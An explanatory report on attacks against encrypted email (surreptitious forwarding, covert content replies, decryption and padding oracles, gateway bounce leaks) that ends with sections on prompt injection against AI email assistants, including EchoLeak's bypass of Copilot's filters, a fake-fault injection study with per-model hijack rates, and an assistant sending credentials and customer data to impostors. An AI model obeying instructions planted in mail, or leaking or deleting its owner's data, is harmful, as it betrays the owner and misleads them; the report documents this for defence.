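Ribeiro had already shown in 2017 that a signed message can change its appearance after delivery if the reader's program fetches a style sheet from an outside server. Only five of the programs tested for the 2019 paper fetched outside style sheets by default. The covert content attack puts the style rules inside the signed message, so the reader's program does not have to fetch anything.

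The attacker also needs no intercepted mail, since anyone who knows Bob's address can write to him and hope for a signed answer. The attacker learns no secrets, though, and gains only if a third party trusts the signature enough to act on it.

### Davis on re-sent and re-signed messages

Eighteen years earlier, Davis (2001), in *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML*, had described how a genuine signature can mislead when someone moves the signed message to a new setting. Suppose Alice signs a message M and encrypts it to Bob. Write {M}_a for M with Alice's signature, and {…}_B for encryption to Bob. Bob can then do this:

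Alice to Bob: {{M}_a}_B

Bob to Charlie: {{M}_a}_C

Bob removes the outer layer of encryption to read the message, then encrypts the signed message again for Charlie. Charlie's program reports a valid signature from Alice, so Charlie concludes that she wrote to him. Davis calls this surreptitious forwarding. In one of his examples, Alice has called off a deal with Bob, and he takes revenge by sending her signed cancellation to her next business partner. In another, he passes her confidential sales plan to a competitor, and her signature makes her look like the source of the leak.

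Reversing the order does not solve the problem. If Alice encrypts first and signs the ciphertext, an attacker who intercepts the message can replace her signature with their own and appear to have written a text they cannot read.

Davis argues that people expect signing and encryption together to work like a secret code shared by two people. When Charlie receives such a message from Alice, he assumes that she sent it, that nobody else has read it and that she meant it for him. But the signature shows only that she wrote it. Davis proposes five repairs, each of which makes one layer refer to the other. The sender can include the recipient's name in the signed text, the sender's name in the encrypted text, or both. The sender can also add a second signature around the encrypted message, or encrypt, sign and encrypt again. The recipient's software must also require this proof, since otherwise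 an attacker can leave it out.

The committees that wrote the standards knew about surreptitious forwarding. According to Davis, the group behind the PEM standard decided that context would usually prevent it, because Charlie would notice a letter that began "Dear Bob". Davis replied that the committees had expected their users to be system administrators and other experienced people, which was no longer realistic. The same reliance on context had led people to tolerate re-sent ciphertext. Surreptitious forwarding works only if the message doesn't reveal that it was meant for someone else, as with a bare "The deal is off", but an attacker who can hide the text can use it whatever it contains.

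### What the tests found

Müller and colleagues tested 24 mail programs in their default settings. At least one attack worked on 17 of the 19 that supported OpenPGP and 21 of the 22 that supported S/MIME. These totals include both programs that an attacker can cause to decrypt or sign and programs in which an attacker can only mislead the final reader of a signed message. They therefore do not mean that nearly every program would reveal the contents of an encrypted message. Counting both kinds is still reasonable, because the signer and the person deceived will probably use different programs.

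Thirteen of the 24 programs would decrypt the letter and quote it in Bob's reply. In seven of them, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, the attacker could hide the letter completely. The other six did not write HTML replies by default, or at all, so the attacker could only place the letter where Bob might overlook it. The thirteen included Claws and Mutt, the only S/MIME programs in which the EFAIL paper had found no way for plaintext to leak. Like every program in the test, they quoted the original message in replies. Outlook was not among the thirteen, because it displays only the first part of such a message.

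Ten programs kept the sender's styling rules in a reply and could therefore sign hidden text. They included Thunderbird, the iPhone's Mail app and the web version of Outlook. In two of the ten, MailMate and Airmail, the researchers first had to get past a filter. Of the remaining fourteen, six rewrote the styling in a simpler form and eight replied in plain text. The attacker could deceive the reader of the signed message in 18 of the 20 programs that displayed HTML by default, because those 18 showed or hid text as the attacker's rules directed.

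Many of the programs that kept Alice's letter safe did so by accident. Almost all of them joined the parts of a message when replying, which was half of what the attack needed, but several decrypted an encrypted part only if it made up the whole message. Their developers told the researchers that this was not originally a security measure. They had not considered partly encrypted messages when they added S/MIME or a PGP plugin. Müller and colleagues conclude that programs with more complete features and better compatibility, which take more work to write, are more likely to serve as decryption oracles.

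The evidence for this comes from the test results and conversations with developers. The researchers did not measure completeness separately, so the finding is better treated as an explanation of their results than as a general law. The explanation is still convincing, because a program cannot leak a part that it cannot decrypt. It also means that a developer may reintroduce the vulnerability when fixing a user's complaint that a message will not open.

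### Three remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to decrypt a message only if the encrypted part makes up the whole message. Alice's letter then stays encrypted when it arrives inside a stranger's message. Jens Müller proposed this to the developers of KMail, a Linux mail program, in *Decryption Oracle based on replying to PGP or S/MIME encrypted emails* (2019). He said he knew of no legitimate use for partly encrypted mail in the modern formats.

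KMail developer Sandro Knauß pointed out that the mailing list software Mailman adds an unencrypted footer to each message it passes on, so every encrypted message sent through a Mailman list becomes partly encrypted. KMail itself let users send an encrypted message with an unencrypted attachment if they explicitly chose to. Knauß said that refusing to decrypt such mail would break his own way of working. He saw a big difference between displaying a malformed message and replying to it.

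The older PGP/Inline format encrypts each part of a message separately, so a program that supports it cannot require a single encrypted part. An attacker can also repackage a message from the newer format so that a program treats it as PGP/Inline. For PGP/Inline messages, Müller and colleagues recommend opening each part in its own window or tab and quoting only the first part in a reply.

Another remedy is to quote the original message in plain text, as eight of the tested programs already did. This defeats the signing attack because the styling rules do not survive in the reply. Müller and colleagues think users would hardly miss the formatting. Plain-text quoting also makes a decrypted message harder to hide, though the attacker can still bury it in a long conversation.

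Disabling HTML in incoming mail would prevent more attacks, but ten of the tested programs had no such option, and businesses expect formatted mail. Filtering out only the dangerous styling would preserve the formatting, but nobody has a complete list of what is dangerous. Müller and colleagues found seven CSS properties that can hide text and expected that there were more.

The third proposal is to require signatures, which could make Bob suspicious if his program showed him that Alice had signed one part of a stranger's message. But most programs either showed no signature for a partly signed message or showed the first one they found, which could be the attacker's own. Some marked the signed part within the message, but the researchers hid the mark with CSS. Müller and colleagues suggest that a company could reject all mail except single-part messages that are signed and then encrypted,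 with a signature that also covers the headers. The company could not then receive mail from most of the outside world.

Bob also cannot protect Alice's letter by himself. Senders usually encrypt messages to their own keys as well, so the attacker can target Alice instead, and her program may have none of these protections.

### Why the developers gave up on warnings

Developers first tried to solve the problem by warning users. In 2017, the company Cure53 audited Enigmail, the Thunderbird add-on, and found that an attacker could slip an encrypted block into a long conversation and wait for a reply. *TBE-01-005 Enigmail*, in which Enigmail's developer, patrick, recorded the finding, describes this as a design flaw that mainly relied on the "unawareness or lazy behavior of users". The auditors recommended a clear warning when someone replied to a partly encrypted message, and Enigmail added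 one.

In April 2019 Jens Müller reported that the attack still worked. The discussion is public in Enigmail's *Leak encrypted emails by replying to benign looking mails* (2019). Patrick Brunschwig, the developer, first declined to do more, since Cure53 had approved the warning. He then adopted what he called a "more radical solution". If a message mixed encrypted and ordinary text, Enigmail would now silently drop everything before the encrypted part and display the rest. Müller later mentioned that an attacker could have made the warning disappear anyway by changing the order of the parts.

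The new rule also affected harmless mail, because Enigmail applied it to signed text as well. A user called Nicki complained that it dropped her customers' words when she replied to them. Customers often answered her signed messages by writing above the quoted original, and Enigmail kept only her old signed text. She asked for the old warning bar back. Brunschwig was willing to discuss improvements but refused to mix decrypted and ordinary text again. He said a warning is "simply not sufficient", because a user can't reliably tell which text had been encrypted.

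KMail developer Daniel Vrátil argued that, by default, KMail decrypted a message only when the user clicked a button, and that the user could then see which part had been encrypted. Müller tested version 5.2.3 and found that a reply included the decrypted text even if the user had never clicked the button. Knauß confirmed that this could happen, because KMail used the same code to prepare a reply as to display a message, and replying triggered decryption whatever the setting. KMail 5.11.2 changed what a reply quotes, so that it no longer combines several encrypted parts without the user noticing.

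The question came up again in the security review of the draft of *RFC 9787*, a document from the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards. One participant wanted to allow risky replies if the user explicitly acknowledged the risk. The answer was that a warning would have to be "pretty sophisticated" to help a normal user understand these attacks, let alone avoid them.

The final guide adopts Knauß's distinction between reading and replying. A program that finds an encrypted part in the wrong place should normally decrypt it, since users want to see whatever they have access to. The program must keep the decrypted text separate from the rest of the message and must not tell the user that the whole message arrived encrypted. A reply must never quote that text. More generally, the guide requires a reply to any encrypted message either to be encrypted or to leave out the quotation.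 This general rule alone would not stop a covert content attack, because the program would encrypt the reply for the attacker.

If the attacker sends Alice's ciphertext by itself, as a properly formed message, the ban on quoting misplaced parts does not apply. Bob can then see the letter, but he has to recognise it, as he did before 2019.

### What Thunderbird does now

Thunderbird has had its own OpenPGP support since version 78. It is stricter than the guide and automatically decrypts a message only if encryption is the outermost layer. This causes problems for some users. In 2021 a user, norbert.adam, reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that he could no longer read mail from a correspondent whose encryption gateway wrapped the encrypted part in another layer. Enigmail had opened these messages, and K-9 on his phone still did. Thunderbird's developers replied that this was the intended behaviour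 and closed the report. He had to copy the ciphertext out of the message source and decrypt it in a separate program.

The rule was incomplete at first. In *RNP-01-008 WP3 Thunderbird*, wsmwk had already passed on a finding that Thunderbird did not properly detect partly encrypted mail. The developer who took on the report discovered that nobody had applied the restriction to the older inline format. Enigmail's code for replacing the visible message with the decrypted part was still in Thunderbird but no longer worked. He proposed that Thunderbird wait for a click before decrypting such a part and then hide everything else.

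Mozilla's automated tests for Thunderbird now open a message with an encrypted block between two pieces of ordinary text, and check that Thunderbird leaves the block encrypted and shows a notice with a button. Clicking the button must open the decrypted text in a new window, without the surrounding text. The separate window matters because hiding the surrounding text is not enough, as the styling flaw that Mozilla fixed in January 2026 showed.

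### Drafts that nobody sent

The covert content attacks require Bob to press "send". *Mailto* (Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that doesn't. It starts with a mailto link, such as those on web pages that open a new message in the visitor's mail program. The link can supply the text of the message as well as the address. Many mail programs save unfinished messages automatically, often in a drafts folder on the mail server.

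The attacker must be able to read Bob's mailbox on the server and get him to open a web page or PDF that triggers the link. A new message then opens on his screen, containing text the attacker supplied. If that text is a captured ciphertext, some programs decrypt it in the composition window and save the result as a draft, which the attacker can read. If Bob's program signs mail by default, it may also sign the draft, giving the attacker his signature on any text they choose. Bob does not have to type or send anything, but he must leave the window open for a while, for example during lunch.

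This worked in three of the 20 programs tested: Thunderbird, Postbox and MailMate. Thunderbird and Postbox normally encrypted drafts, and exposed the decrypted text only if the user had set up both OpenPGP and S/MIME and made S/MIME the default. All three programs signed drafts only if the user had chosen to sign mail by default, which some companies require. The signature might also mislead automated systems. Müller and colleagues mention energy-sector gateways that rely on signed S/MIME messages to manage critical business processes.

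The same study found four programs in which a link could attach files from Bob's disk to an outgoing message, including the file that holds his private keys. This attack steals the keys, whereas the draft attack only causes Bob's program to use them.

The remedies for drafts are simpler than those for replies, because hardly anyone needs the features involved. Müller and colleagues recommend that a mail program decrypt only messages it has received, sign only at the moment of sending, and encrypt drafts to the user alone. Because the link can also choose the recipient, the attacker could read a draft encrypted to that recipient. *RFC 9787*, the IETF guide, includes the rules on signing and encrypting drafts. Under it, drafts are left unsigned because a signature implies a commitment, and someone with access to the server could use a signed draft to claim that the user had made one.

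### What Bob agreed to

Cure53's remark about unaware or lazy users is fair for six of the thirteen programs, where Bob could have found Alice's letter by scrolling through the message. In the other seven, neither care nor training could have helped him recognise the letter, because it was not on his screen.

The recipient decided to answer a polite question, and his program treated that decision as permission to send the stranger everything it had decrypted. The program had usually decrypted the encrypted letter when he opened the message, but the older version of KMail did so when he replied, even though he had left the message undecrypted. Similarly, the commander agreed to sign an answer to a harmless question, and his program signed a declaration of war along with it.

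Bob's involvement still limits the attacker, who has to write something Bob will want to answer and then wait for his reply. The 2019 study does not show how often that would succeed, because Müller and colleagues tested programs, not people. They consider the need for a reply a weak requirement, since people use email to reply to others, including strangers. Bob could have protected Alice's letter only by not replying, and he could see no reason to leave the message unanswered.

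## Bounce messages from an encryption gateway: an automatic deputy, 2026

Many organisations keep their employees' private keys on an encryption gateway, a mail server between the organisation and the internet, rather than on the employees' own computers. The gateway decrypts messages as they arrive and passes the readable text to the ordinary mail server, so an employee such as Bob can use any mail program. *Content-Type* (Ising, Poddebniak and colleagues, 2023), a study of decryption oracles in email, gives the usual reasons for using a gateway. Organisations want to scan incoming mail for threats and spam, and some have a legal duty to archive it. They can do neither if only Bob can decrypt his mail. It is also easier to manage everyone's certificates in one place.

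The covert content attacks needed Bob to reply to a message, but an encryption gateway automatically decrypts every message that arrives for him. An attacker still needs a way to get the decrypted text back. In June 2026, the gateway vendor CipherMail disclosed that bounce messages, the notices mail servers send when they cannot deliver a message, could provide one.

### What came back in the bounce

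Brinkers (2026) described the problem in *Five vulnerabilities in CipherMail Gateway*, posted on the company's blog on 8 June after a report by Andris Suter-Dörig, Matteo Scarlata and Kenny Paterson of ETH Zurich. The other vulnerabilities were variants of EFAIL and ways to make a message look more trustworthy than it was.

The sender of an email supplies a return address for failure notices, separate from the "From" line that the reader sees. If a server accepts a message and then cannot deliver it, perhaps because the mailbox is full or the user doesn't exist, it sends a bounce to the return address. The bounce traditionally quotes the failed message.

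An attacker who has a copy of Alice's encrypted letter can send it to the gateway with their own return address. The gateway decrypts the letter and forwards it to the next server. If delivery then fails, the bounce can return the decrypted letter to the attacker. The attacker needs only one bounce, and authenticated encryption helps no more than it did against direct exfiltration.

CipherMail also describes a slower leak, which works even if the bounce leaves out the text. The gateway adds header lines that record how it processed a message. When a bounce includes those lines, the attacker can tell whether the gateway could decrypt the message. Each message reveals one bit, as in Bleichenbacher's attack on web servers, and those bits can be enough to recover the whole text.

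### How yes-or-no answers reveal a message

Serge Vaudenay described the method in 2002. Cipher block chaining (CBC) encrypts only whole blocks, so the sender's program fills the last block with padding. It adds one byte with the value 1 if one byte is missing, two bytes each with the value 2 if two are missing, and so on. The recipient's program checks the padding after decrypting. Anything that reveals the result of this check to an attacker is a **padding oracle**.

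In CBC, each plaintext block is P_i = D_k(C_i) XOR C_(i-1). The attacker wants the last byte of P_i. They submit C_i as the final block of a message, after a block of their own, and try different values for the last byte of that block. Usually only one of the 256 possible values makes the plaintext end in a 1, which is valid padding. In the earlier one-byte example, D_k(C_i) was 01011010 at the position in question, so the value that succeeds is 01011011:

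01011010 XOR 01011011 = 00000001, valid padding

The attacker does not know 01011010 in advance. But once the oracle has accepted 01011011, they can XOR it with 00000001 to get 01011010, and XOR that with the original ciphertext byte to get the plaintext:

01011010 XOR 01101011 = 00110001, the digit 1

They can then recover the byte before it by aiming for an ending of two 2s, and work backwards through the block.

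Each byte takes about 128 queries on average and at most 256. At one bounce per query, CipherMail calculates about 2,000 bounces for a 16-byte block, 8,000 for a 64-byte line that might contain a password, and 134 million for a megabyte. The megabyte would take about 15.5 days at 100 messages a second. CipherMail admits that the attack is "loud", since the operator would see an enormous number of bounces, but considers it feasible against a target worth months of effort.

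These figures are calculated, not measured in a trial, and they assume the attacker can keep up the rate and receives a bounce every time. The attack would usually be easier than the megabyte example suggests. By the same arithmetic, a letter of 2,000 characters would take about 256,000 bounces, or roughly seven hours at ten a second.

OpenPGP's chaining method uses no padding, so this attack does not apply to it. Bleichenbacher's attack, which targets the encrypted session key, applies in principle to both standards. Ising and colleagues found that in the worst case it would take between 2^19 and 2^26 queries (about 500,000 to 67 million) against the S/MIME libraries they examined, and 2^46 (about 70 trillion) against two OpenPGP libraries. OpenPGP stores a checksum and an algorithm number with the session key, and the libraries check both, so an altered ciphertext almost never passes and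 the attacker learns very little from each failure.

### Why most mail programs were not vulnerable

Before 2023, researchers generally considered such attacks impractical against email. A web server answers each query at once, but an email goes unread until its recipient opens it, and the sender does not see the result. For an attack to work, Bob would have to open thousands of strange messages and report the result of each one.

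Ising and colleagues investigated whether a mail program's network traffic could reveal the result instead. Their attacker has a captured ciphertext, can send mail to Bob, and can watch but not read the encrypted traffic between his mail program and his mail server. Mail programs can download the parts of a message separately. If a program stops downloading when it fails to decrypt a part, the traffic pattern shows whether decryption succeeded.

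The researchers tested 19 programs that supported S/MIME. Ten could not handle several encrypted parts in one message. Another seven downloaded a message's contents only when the user opened it, and MailMate always downloaded whole messages. That left Apple's Mail app for the iPhone, which downloaded and decrypted the parts one by one in the background.

Even there the padding attack failed, because the app looked only at the last byte of the padding and displayed the damaged message anyway. But it did check that the decrypted text contained an empty line, which separates the headers from the body in an email. This check created a **format oracle**, which is more general than a padding oracle and reveals whether a decrypted text has some expected form.

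The empty-line oracle requires more queries than a padding oracle because the attacker must first get two neighbouring bytes right at the same time. There are 65,536 combinations, so this takes 32,768 queries on average. The other 14 bytes of the block take about 128 each, which brings the total to 34,560. If the text contains only ordinary English characters, the average falls to 9,088. Ising and colleagues reduced the number of emails by testing many guesses in each one. A block of ordinary text then took at least 224 emails and about 12 minutes on average.

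They tried the attack in a laboratory on an idle iPhone 13 with the screen on and the Mail app running. In 20 runs without the shortcut, recovering a block known to contain only hexadecimal characters took 11 minutes on average. At that speed, the attack is practical for a password-reset code but hardly practical for a long letter. Apple acknowledged the report in October 2021 and was still investigating fixes in September 2022.

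As in the 2019 tests, the other programs had escaped mainly because they lacked useful features. Downloading parts separately saves mobile data, and decrypting in the background lets a phone show a preview of a new message. In *Tapping Into Format Oracles in Email End-to-End Encryption*, a message to the OpenPGP standards group, Brinkmann (2023) warned that such limitations can change over time and asked the group to minimise format oracles in the standard itself.

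A gateway can't rely on missing features of this kind, since its purpose is to decrypt everyone's mail automatically.

### Google's rejection notices

Google had already encountered this problem. Its business customers can upload their S/MIME private keys so that Gmail can decrypt and display their mail. In August 2020, according to Ising and colleagues, Google began rejecting encrypted messages without a valid signature. This was a defence against EFAIL, an attack whose altered messages cannot carry a valid signature.

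To look for the signature, Google's server had to decrypt the message while the sender was still connected. If the padding was invalid, decryption failed and the server accepted the message. If the padding was valid, the server checked for the signature and rejected the message with an error about the missing signature. The attacker could therefore infer from a rejection that the padding was valid.

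The researchers built a working attack that needed about 128 attempts per byte and no action by the recipient. Google limited requests from a single IP address only after about 1,000, enough for roughly eight bytes, and the researchers did not consider this a real obstacle. Google soon stopped rejecting unsigned messages, and now marks them as suspicious and does not load their images automatically.

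Google opened a new output channel while trying to block another, the web request. The harm came from reporting the result of the signature check to the sender, not from the check itself. Ising and colleagues suggest telling the recipient about blocked mail rather than the sender.

### Sending the bounces somewhere else

CipherMail's main fix follows the same principle. When a message arrives encrypted, version 6.3.3 of the gateway can replace its return address with an internal one. If the message cannot be delivered, the bounce then goes to a mailbox inside the organisation. The gateway keeps the original address in a header so that staff can see who supposedly sent the message.

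The replacement has to happen even if decryption fails. Otherwise the attacker would receive bounces only for failures, and a missing bounce would reveal that decryption had succeeded. CipherMail found that its software had not been marking PGP messages as encrypted when it could not decrypt them, and an attacker would be likely to send exactly such messages. Version 6.3.3 marks them as soon as it detects the encryption.

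The new version also removes the message body from bounces that the gateway itself generates. This would not be enough on its own, because the remaining headers contain the yes-or-no answer. The next mail server may also generate the bounce, and the gateway does not control what that server quotes. CipherMail therefore calls the change of return address the primary control.

That control is off by default, so an administrator has to switch it on and supply the internal address, whereas the new EFAIL filters work as soon as the customer upgrades. CipherMail's announcement that 6.3.3 fixes all five vulnerabilities overstates the fix for this one, because an upgraded gateway with default settings can still leak through another server's bounces. Customers on version 5 do not get any of the fixes.

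The default calls for caution because honest senders also depend on bounces. If Alice writes to Bob when his mailbox is full, she will no longer hear about it unless someone inside the organisation tells her. CipherMail advises customers to choose a mailbox that somebody watches.

The control acts only on the output channel, so the gateway still decrypts Alice's letter when a stranger sends it and still passes the text on. Unlike authenticated encryption, which CipherMail also recommends, the control protects old ciphertexts as well as new ones. But any other route from the decrypted text to the attacker needs its own defence.

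### Do other gateways have the same problem?

CipherMail says the problem affects encryption gateways in general. This follows from their design, because any gateway that decrypts mail and passes it on hands it to servers that may return it to the supposed sender. The Google case also shows that a quite different service could leak the same kind of signal. But a vendor has an interest in presenting its own fault as an industry-wide one, so evidence from a competitor would be valuable.

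The same ETH researchers had already examined SEPPmail's encryption gateway, which is widely used in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. InfoGuard Labs, a security research team, refers to several thousand installations visible on the internet. SEPPmail thanks the ETH researchers in its *Hall of Fame* for reporting several vulnerabilities, some critical, in November 2025. In a notice of 25 February, SEPPmail (2026) reported that it had patched the critical issues in its cloud service in November and in release 15.0.1 of its self-hosted product. The ETH group does not appear to have published a paper on either gateway, so the public details come from the vendors and from vulnerability databases.

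Some of the findings closely resemble the older attacks on mail programs. According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, SEPPmail's gateway decrypted inline PGP messages without separating them from the surrounding unencrypted text. Mail programs had the same flaw in 2019. A later fix dealt with decrypted text that contained its own message structure. SEPPmail explains that a mail program might misinterpret this structure and send the secret text to the attacker. Since release 15.0.5, the gateway encodes everything it decrypts with PGP so that mail programs cannot mistake it for structure. SEPPmail's *New Appliance Release 15.0.5* (2026) also lists a fix for a fault that made the gateway treat a failed PGP decryption as successful.

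Other findings concerned whose mail the gateway would decrypt. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-27444* (2026) describes a flaw in how the gateway read addresses in message headers, which could let an attacker fake a message's source or decrypt it. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-29131* (2026) describes another flaw, which could let an attacker with a specially crafted email address read mail encrypted for other users. BOLL's *SEPPmail has published a software update to fix multiple vulnerabilities* identifies this as the finding called "PGP Decryption Recipient LDAP Injection". LDAP is a protocol for querying directories, so the name suggests that the gateway treated part of the address as directory query code. This would be an older kind of injection, like SQL injection. SEPPmail rated it medium, while the CERT.hr record scores it 7.5 out of 10.

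SEPPmail's *New Appliance Release 15.0.3* (2026) does not list a fix for bounces of decrypted mail, and neither does the announcement for 15.0.5. CipherMail's general claim is therefore plausible, but SEPPmail's announcements do not confirm it. Both products had another weakness, in the labels such as "signed" that gateways often add to the subject line after checking a signature. Attackers could forge CipherMail's labels with look-alike letters from other alphabets, and SEPPmail's 15.0.3 fixes include one for a fault called "Unicode Subject Tags". CipherMail warns customers not to base automated decisions on these labels.

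SEPPmail's later releases also show how maintaining compatibility can weaken a repair. After the company switched to a stricter PGP library, some customers' gateways could not decrypt non-standard messages that lacked integrity data. Release 15.0.6 runs some internal tests on such messages and then ignores the missing data, because SEPPmail reasons that the protection was absent anyway. That is true of an old message from an honest sender, but EFAIL succeeded against mail programs that accepted messages without an integrity code.

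### No reader at either end

Of the conventional cases, the gateway is the most like an AI assistant with access to a key, because software both decrypts the stranger's message and responds to the stranger, possibly without anyone seeing the message. In the reply attacks, Bob read at least part of the message and decided to answer it.

The fault is also hard to locate in any single program, as it was at Tymshare. The gateway has permission to use Bob's key on all mail addressed to him, whoever sent it. The server behind it has permission to write to outsiders when delivery fails. Both permissions are reasonable, but the leak occurs because the gateway passes decrypted text to the server. Connecting an assistant to decrypting software and letting it send mail gives both permissions to a single agent.

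A gateway does not act on the meaning of the text it decrypts, so an attacker can get back only the message they submitted or a sign that decryption succeeded. This means they must already have the ciphertext. An engineer can also find and change how the gateway addresses bounces. An assistant that writes its own replies can include anything it has read, such as a letter the attacker never intercepted, and it has no fixed rule for addressing those replies that an engineer could correct.

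## Email agents that act on instructions in incoming mail

The published attacks on AI email assistants show how easily a stranger's message can change what an assistant does. These attacks concern unencrypted mailboxes, so they involve no private keys.

### Three ingredients of a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together mean an assistant can leak its owner's data: it has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can control, and it can communicate with the outside world. The attacker can put instructions in that content to collect the private data and send it out, and the model may follow them.

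Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown such leaks since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data left, rather than by making the model refuse. That doesn't help people who assemble their own assistants from MCP servers, because no single vendor controls the combination. A mailbox tool that can both read and send mail has all three ingredients by itself: access to private messages, input from anyone who emails the user, and the ability to send mail to anyone.

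### EchoLeak: a leak from an assistant that could not send mail

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to extract data from it, even though it could not send email at the time. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee a normal-looking email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves that email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email lead the model to put confidential details into the web address of a picture in its answer. The program that displays the answer then requests the picture, which sends the details to the attacker.

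EFAIL used the same output channel to leak emails the attacker had already captured. In EchoLeak, the model selected the data to put in the URL, so the attacker did not need to know which documents existed.

Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but it missed the email because the text read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The display loaded pictures only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. That service was also a confused deputy, because it used its approved status on behalf of whoever supplied the address.

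Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the employee does have to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the message. So the attacker has to wait, as in the covert content attacks, but only for the employee to use the assistant normally.

Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. His description seems more accurate, since EchoLeak was also a demonstration without a known victim. It shows that removing an email agent's tool for sending mail does not necessarily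 stop it from leaking data.

A similar problem appeared a year later in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork. Willison explains in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that its agents needed approval to send email anywhere except the user's own inbox. Messages sent there could contain external images, and when the user opened a message, the request for an image could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

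### A false fault report, tested on 63 applications

The broadest evidence on email agents comes from *Your Mailbox Is Mine* by Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), who have since extended it to models from 2026. In the study, the attacker knows the victim's address and can send mail to it, but has no access to the victim's device, password or agent.

In the most familiar kind of prompt injection, the attacker tells the model to drop its task and do something else. Four standard versions succeeded in only about 5% to 8% of trials. Wu and colleagues say this is because such an instruction competes with the developer's instructions and the owner's request, and its purpose is obvious. Their own method makes the email look like evidence of a fault in the mail system and presents the attacker's goal as part of the repair. The model can then treat the attacker's action as a step towards completing the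 owner's task. The agents they tested did not check whether the fault was real, although they could have done so by querying the mail server.

The researchers built agents with four common programming frameworks and six models. They tried to make each agent do four things: send private mail to the attacker, send phishing messages to the owner's contacts, give the owner a false answer, and fill the drafts folder or delete mail. They used five messages for each combination of framework, model and goal, for a total of 480 trials.

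The researchers confirmed each hijack by its effects, without relying on the agent's report. The private email had to arrive in the attacker's account, or the phishing message had to reach the contact's. A false answer had to match the attacker's text exactly. For the last goal, the mailbox had to contain at least ten new drafts or have lost the targeted messages. All the accounts belonged to the researchers, and the private data was invented.

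The attack succeeded in 353 of the 480 trials, or 73.5%. The best competing method, which repeatedly refines the message using another model, reached 33%. Messages that only imitated the official style of a mail administrator succeeded in 22.5% of trials. When the researchers removed the false fault from their own messages, the success rate fell to 23%.

Wu and colleagues then tested 63 existing email applications, selected from 104 candidates on GitHub and Hugging Face. They tried only to extract a private email, first using Gmail with all six models and then GPT-5.2 with ten mail services. The attack eventually succeeded on every combination.

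| Model | Success rate in the 480 trials | Average attempts to hijack an application |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5% | 2.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 1.92 |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.75% | 1.57 |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.5% | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | 1.41 |

The researchers counted how many attempts they needed for the first success, so the perfect result does not mean that every message worked. In the Gmail tests, they needed 696 attempts for 378 hijacks, a success rate of about 54%, compared with 77% for the same goal in the controlled trials. Their total of 870 tested combinations also appears to count 63 twice, since the results for GPT-5.2 with Gmail are in both sets of tests. Neither point makes the applications look much safer, because an attacker can easily send a second email.

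The sample limits the conclusion because applications found on GitHub and Hugging Face may have weaker protection than the assistants that Microsoft and Google build into their mail services. Fifty-seven of the 63 carried out sensitive operations without asking the owner for confirmation. The other six required confirmation, which limits the damage but does not stop an agent from giving its owner a false answer.

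In 48 of the 127 failed trials, the model doubted or ignored the supposed fault, or did not accept the proposed repair. It explicitly refused in only 16, and in another 12 the agent asked for confirmation or further permission. Many of the rest failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as a wrong tool or a missing permission. Two reviewers read the models' written reasoning in all 353 successful trials and concluded that the model had treated the fault as real in every one. This supports the researchers' explanation, though the reviewers were looking for that pattern, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what determined its action.

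Warnings in the agent's instructions did little. Four general-purpose warnings left the attack success rate between 71% and 73%, and a more specific one about unverified claims left it at 61%. Using a model to detect suspicious messages left it at about 70%. Two tools that check an agent's actions before they take effect reduced it to 27% and 37.5%.

Wu and colleagues also built a prototype that queries the mail server to see whether the claimed fault exists, then checks whether the proposed action and recipient fit the owner's request. It stopped all 480 attacks, but they designed it against their own attack. The first check would not help against an attacker who gave a different reason for the same action, though the second is more general.

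The researchers reported their findings to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk, including the developers of all four frameworks. The reports led to 16 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The researchers withheld the catalogue numbers because the flaws were still unfixed at publication.

Willison's test does not cover all of these attacks. An attacker needs all three ingredients to make an agent send them private mail, but can make it delete mail or mislead its owner even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out. If the agent can sign mail, the attacker needs the signed message to leave the mailbox, but the agent doesn't need access to private mail because the attacker can supply all of the text.

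### When a polite request is enough

While the messages in Wu and colleagues' study misrepresented the state of the mail system, the attacker in *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), a study by the security company Varonis, simply asked for things. The researchers built an email assistant called Pinchy on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents, and connected it to a Gmail account containing invented business data. They tested it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and tried two sets of standing instructions, one concerned only with productivity and one that also warned about phishing and told Pinchy to verify senders.

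In one test, someone using an outside Gmail account posed as the team leader, Dan, and said he needed access to a test system during an emergency. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and login details. In another, someone who claimed to be working from home asked for the latest customer list, and Pinchy sent the details of 247 companies. It failed both tests even with the stricter instructions. In its reasoning afterwards, Pinchy wrote that it had broken the rule about verifying identities.

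Pinchy handled technical deception better. One email offered a gift card through a fake website. With the basic instructions, Pinchy visited the site and entered made-up login details before recognising the fraud. With the stricter instructions, it refused immediately. Another email asked it to authorise a malicious application through a genuine Google login page. Under both sets of instructions, Pinchy checked where the login would lead and stopped.

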